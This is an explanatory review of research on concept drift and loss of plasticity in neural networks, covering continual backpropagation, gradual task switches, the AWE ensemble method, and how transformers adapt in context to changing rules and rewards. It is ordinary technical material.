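Retraining from scratch removes these defects, but Dohare and colleagues note that it may cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Their alternative, continual backpropagation, resets a few units at a time. It adds three operations to each ordinary training step:

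1. Update a score of each unit's usefulness, which is a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Add a tiny fraction of the units to a counter. New units don't count until they reach a minimum age.
3. When the counter exceeds one, replace the least useful of the older units. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the network's predictions until training gives it a role.

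In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the method replaced a fraction of 0.00001 of the units per step, or about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 steps. This is a kind of forgetting rate, but it affects only the units that contribute least. The network showed no loss of plasticity and classified 76.1% of the images correctly at the end. The method also had the best results on the ImageNet tasks.

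Dohare and colleagues conclude that continual learning needs a steady supply of randomness in addition to gradient descent, but their own results are less clear. L2 regularization, which pulls all weights toward zero at every step and adds no randomness, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. L2 regularization wasn't enough in the experiment with 100 kinds of object, where the standard network already used it. Dohare and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the same 5,000-task problem, so a user who can't test settings in advance might do worse.

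Later work has refined the resets and questioned how often they are needed. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) resets units partially, changing less useful units more. On a walking task with changing friction, this prevented a collapse over 400 million steps. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that adding continual backpropagation generally did not improve on the base method in a set of simulated robot tasks. The paper concludes that these networks were limited by how well they kept what they had learned, which resets do not improve.

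Researchers also disagree about which internal change matters most. Prakash, He and colleagues found, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, that before a network fails on a new task, its loss surface becomes flat in most directions, so gradient steps do little to reduce the loss. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the fraction of inputs for which each unit is active. The distribution of these firing rates tracked plasticity across training methods, tasks and network designs. An engineer could monitor it without knowing when the data changed.

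### Abrupt changes are harder on a network

Most experiments on plasticity switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, varied how abrupt the switch was. In one test, a small network had to memorize random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. With abrupt switches, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. The gradual version first blended the old labels into a state in which all labels were equally likely, then blended that into the new labels. When each step covered 2% of the transition, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Two steps of 50% helped, but much less.

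A small language model that had to learn a series of ciphers showed the same pattern. L2 regularization and resets of dormant units failed to preserve its plasticity. Shrinking all weights and adding noise worked well on the ciphers but was unreliable on images, so the best remedy depends on the type of network and task.

One explanation for why neural networks handle gradual drift better than large jumps is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow. After a large jump, gradient descent from the old weights may lead to a poor solution. For simple classification rules, theory predicts the opposite, with rare jumps causing fewer mistakes than steady drift of the same total size. That result assumes a learner that starts afresh after each jump, whereas these networks continue from their old weights.

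Liu and Mou suggest blending as a remedy for changes that really are abrupt. The network would then train for a while on partly outdated or uninformative labels, so an online learner that has to predict during this period would probably make more mistakes than one that trained on the new labels immediately.

### Running several copies of a deep network

Baby, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, adapt a network by running several copies with different starting times. Their method, AWE, treats the network and its training procedure as a black box, so it works with any design. Data arrive in rounds, each with a batch of examples, and the method does the following:

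1. It divides time into blocks of many different lengths and starts a fresh copy of the network at the beginning of each block.
2. After each round, it trains the running copies on part of the new examples and holds back the rest for testing.
3. It estimates each copy's current accuracy on the held-back examples with Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling test, which includes older rounds as long as the copy's accuracy looks stable.
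4. It predicts with an average of the copies, weighted by estimated accuracy, or with the best single copy if that one scores at least as well.

The blocks resemble those of Daniely and colleagues, but AWE adds a second set that overlaps the first. Suppose a stream has 1,024 rounds and the relation changes at round 400. At round 513, every running block in the first set started at either round 1 or round 513, so its copy has either too much old data or no data. A block in the second set started at round 417, so its copy has trained on 96 of the 113 rounds since the change and on nothing older. Baby and colleagues proved that there is always a running copy that has trained only on data from after the last change, and on at least a quarter of that data.

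Tests of the method used satellite images, news headlines and research papers that had changed naturally over the years. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the average accuracy of five training procedures, over three runs. Fine-tuning is plain further training. EWC and SI limit changes to weights that were important for old data, and IRM and CORAL look for relations that hold across different sets of data.

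| Training procedure | Images, AWE | Images, Daniely and colleagues | Headlines, AWE | Headlines, Daniely and colleagues | Papers, AWE | Papers, Daniely and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.83 | −3.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 | −3.95 |
| EWC | 2.20 | −3.50 | 0.72 | −0.53 | 0.36 | −3.87 |
| SI | 1.52 | −4.19 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.45 | −3.97 |
| IRM | 0.55 | −6.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.13 | −2.67 |
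| CORAL | 3.24 | −2.98 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.67 | −1.16 |

AWE improved every procedure on every data set, whereas the older method reduced accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases. Most of AWE's gains are small for a method that trains several networks at once. Some of the gain may be unrelated to drift, because averaging several networks often improves accuracy even on unchanging data. But in most cases AWE beat versions of itself that used blocks of a single length, so mixing different memory lengths probably helped. It still lost accuracy in some rounds, which Baby and colleagues attribute to abrupt changes, since AWE weights the networks by how well they did before the latest round.

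### Learning from examples in the context

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier items in a sequence. It can infer a rule from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. How it treats old examples depends on the sequences it was trained on. If the rule often changed partway through those sequences, training favors weights that discount examples from before a change.

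Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers on sequences of 30 input and output pairs. The output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and these weights changed once, after a random pair between the 10th and 20th. In the 5,000 test sequences, the change always came after the 12th pair. One group of models received no information about the timing, a second received the range of possible times, a third received the exact time in advance, and a fourth received the exact time only after the change.

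The uninformed models predicted less accurately even before the change, because their forecasts had to allow for the possibility that it had already happened. Suppose the first 11 pairs clearly follow one rule, and that rule predicts 2.0 for the 12th. The change is equally likely to come after any pair from the 11th to the 20th, so there is a 10% chance that it has just happened. The average prediction over all possible new rules is 0, so the best forecast is 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. If the old rule still holds at the 19th pair, the chance rises to 50%, and the best forecast for the 20th is half the old rule's prediction. A model told that the change comes after the 12th pair can forecast 2.0 for the 12th.

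All models made large errors on the 13th pair. The model that knew the time of the change in advance did about as badly as a forecast made without any data, and the errors of the others were almost ten times as high. By calculation, applying an unrelated old rule should only about double the error of a forecast without data, so the reported jump is larger than the design seems to allow. One step later, the model that had just been told the time of the change did as well as the one that had known it in advance. The uninformed models needed several more pairs to recover.

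Averaging over the possible changepoints, weighted by their probabilities, is the best strategy when the time of the change is unknown. The model given only the range closely matched this strategy's error at every step. An uninformed model did too in a second test, in which a moving system changed its dynamics partway through 40 steps. Dudley and colleagues point out that "uninformed" is a loose description. These models had been trained on thousands of changes between the 10th and 20th pairs, so they had in effect learned the range. The experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a change after the 5th pair, or to two changes.

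Dudley and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out this averaging. In their construction, one layer keeps running totals of the data, and later layers subtract the total at each possible changepoint from the latest total. For example, subtracting the total through pair 12 from the total through pair 20 leaves the total for pairs 13 to 20. Each possible changepoint needs its own attention head, a component that looks up earlier items, so 11 possible times need 11 heads and a known time needs only one. The proof shows that suitable weights exist. The trained models make nearly the same predictions, but the proof does not show that they work this way.

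### Old examples that help by contradiction

Data from before a change can remain useful even when the new rule contradicts all of them. In one version of the experiment, each new weight was the old weight with its sign reversed, plus a little noise. Suppose there is one weight, and the learner estimates from the first 12 pairs that it is 2.0, give or take 0.1. If the noise in the reversal has a standard deviation of 0.2, the learner can predict, before seeing any new pairs, that the new weight is −2.0, give or take about 0.22. The transformer that knew when the change would come matched a Bayesian learner that used this relationship.

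Methods that reuse old data only if they agree with recent data, such as capped reuse, would discard the first 12 pairs here. The transformer could use these pairs because the reversal occurred throughout its training sequences.

Known dates of change can also help a model that has already been trained. Dudley and colleagues gave an existing forecasting model data on infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, with the distance in time to a known policy change as an extra input. The extra input reduced the error of three-step-ahead forecasts by about 25% when they were made just before the policy change, and the benefit faded as data from after the change came in.

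### A transformer trained on rules that never change

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested a transformer trained only on sequences whose probabilities stayed fixed within each sequence. Each symbol was a pair of states, and each state had its own table of probabilities for the next state. Every sequence had new tables. In the test, Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both tables after 256 symbols without signaling the change to the model.

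The transformer had almost the same loss before the change, at the jump and during the slow recovery as an exact Bayesian learner that knew how the training sequences were generated and assumed, as in those sequences, that the tables never change. At symbol 1,024, replacing one table still added 0.173 bits of loss per symbol. If the learner treats the two states separately, replacing both tables should add twice as much, or 0.345 bits, and the measured value was 0.350. By then the transformer had read three times as many symbols from the new tables as from the old ones, but the old ones still affected its predictions, as they do for a full-memory learner.

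In another test, they scrambled the names of the 64 possible symbols. The scrambled sequences no longer fitted the pattern of two separate states, so no amount of context could make the Bayesian learner's forecasts right. In one setting, the Bayesian learner's loss was predicted to level off at 2.24 bits per symbol above the best possible. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was 2.31 bits above the best possible and the Bayesian learner's was 2.30. A transformer can therefore adapt from its context only to the kinds of relation its training prepared it for, just as a Bayesian learner is limited to its list of hypotheses.

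### Recency bias in attention

Some transformers are built to give recent items more weight. Gated linear attention, a faster variant of ordinary attention, keeps a running summary of the sequence and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new item. This is exponential forgetting, and a factor of λ gives an effective memory of about 1/(1−λ) items.

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analyzed a one-layer model that predicts from examples of a linear rule with ten drifting weights. At each step, every weight is multiplied by γ and random noise with variance 0.01 is added. The table applies their error formula to γ = 0.95 and 100 examples. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.03.

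| Factor λ | Effective memory | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 100 examples | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.84 |

The best factor λ is about 0.9, so the model should forget somewhat faster than the rule changes. Qin and colleagues describe this forgetting as a learnable recency bias, but in their analysis and experiments they set λ by hand and trained only the other weights. The results show that recency bias helps on drifting data, but not that training finds the right amount. The original design computes the factor from the data for every item, so training might find the right amount there.

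Qin and colleagues also report that the one-layer model had lower errors than least-mean-squares (LMS) updates and recursive least squares, but these were weak baselines. LMS had an error of 0.26 for γ = 0.8 and 1.01 for γ = 0.95, while forecasting zero gives 0.28 and 1.03. They used the same step size and forgetting rate for every speed of drift, and better settings would probably have lowered the baselines' errors.

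A language model with λ = 0.9 classified the sentiment of film reviews more accurately than one with full memory. Qin and colleagues attribute this to drift in real data, but what makes a review positive does not change from one example in a prompt to the next. Favoring recent examples may have helped for some other reason.

### Choosing actions when rewards change

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer with fixed weights can adapt to changing rewards with dynamic regret of the best possible order, ignoring logarithms. If the rewards stay constant within each of J periods over T rounds, the regret is at most of order √(JT), which is about 71 for five periods and 1,000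 rounds. By contrast, the regret of a transformer that imitates an algorithm for constant rewards can grow in proportion to T.

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate MASTER, an existing algorithm with this guarantee. MASTER runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on time windows of several lengths and restarts it when a test finds that the rewards have changed. In the transformer, some layers hide data from outside the chosen window, and others clear the stored results after a change.

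The conditions require at least on the order of T³ log T training runs, and layers whose size grows roughly as T⁴. For 200 rounds, ignoring constants, that means about 40 million training runs and layers with 10 billion units. Layers of this size are far beyond current practice, although Chen and colleagues suggest that modern language models easily meet such requirements. Their own experiments used a 16-layer transformer and at most several hundred thousand training examples.

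In those experiments, the transformer did about as well as MASTER and sometimes better. In one environment, all rewards rose during two periods of 50 rounds. As described, this doesn't seem to change which option is best, so forgetting would hardly matter. In the other, rewards rose, fell and changed sign in a regular cycle over 200 rounds, which repeatedly turned good options into bad ones. The test cycles lasted 56 and 40 rounds, compared with 50 to 200 in training. The transformer may therefore have learned to follow cycles of this kind, which would be less useful if rewards changed at unpredictable times.

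### Outdated evidence and deployed language models

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release, so a deployed model learns about later changes mainly from its context. Feder and Urbanke predict that such a model will adapt to a shift in its context as slowly as a Bayesian learner that assumes no change. They derived this prediction from artificial sequences of at most 64 different symbols and from transformers with at most 26 million parameters. It may not hold for models trained on ordinary text, where topics, speakers and facts often change within a document. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian learning to fail where the training data don't come from a stable set of sources.

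Language models that act as agents can face concept drift over long periods. Suppose a customer service agent has 50 solved refund cases in its context, and the company changed its refund rules yesterday. The old cases are now misleading, but they will be useful again if the company reverses its decision next month. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, argue that common evaluations, which test an agent on new tasks or with longer prompts, do not show whether it recovers after a change or ignores outdated examples. They recommend measuring performance step by step after a change, varying how often changes happen and how visible they are, and checking how much outdated evidence in the context worsens an agent's results.
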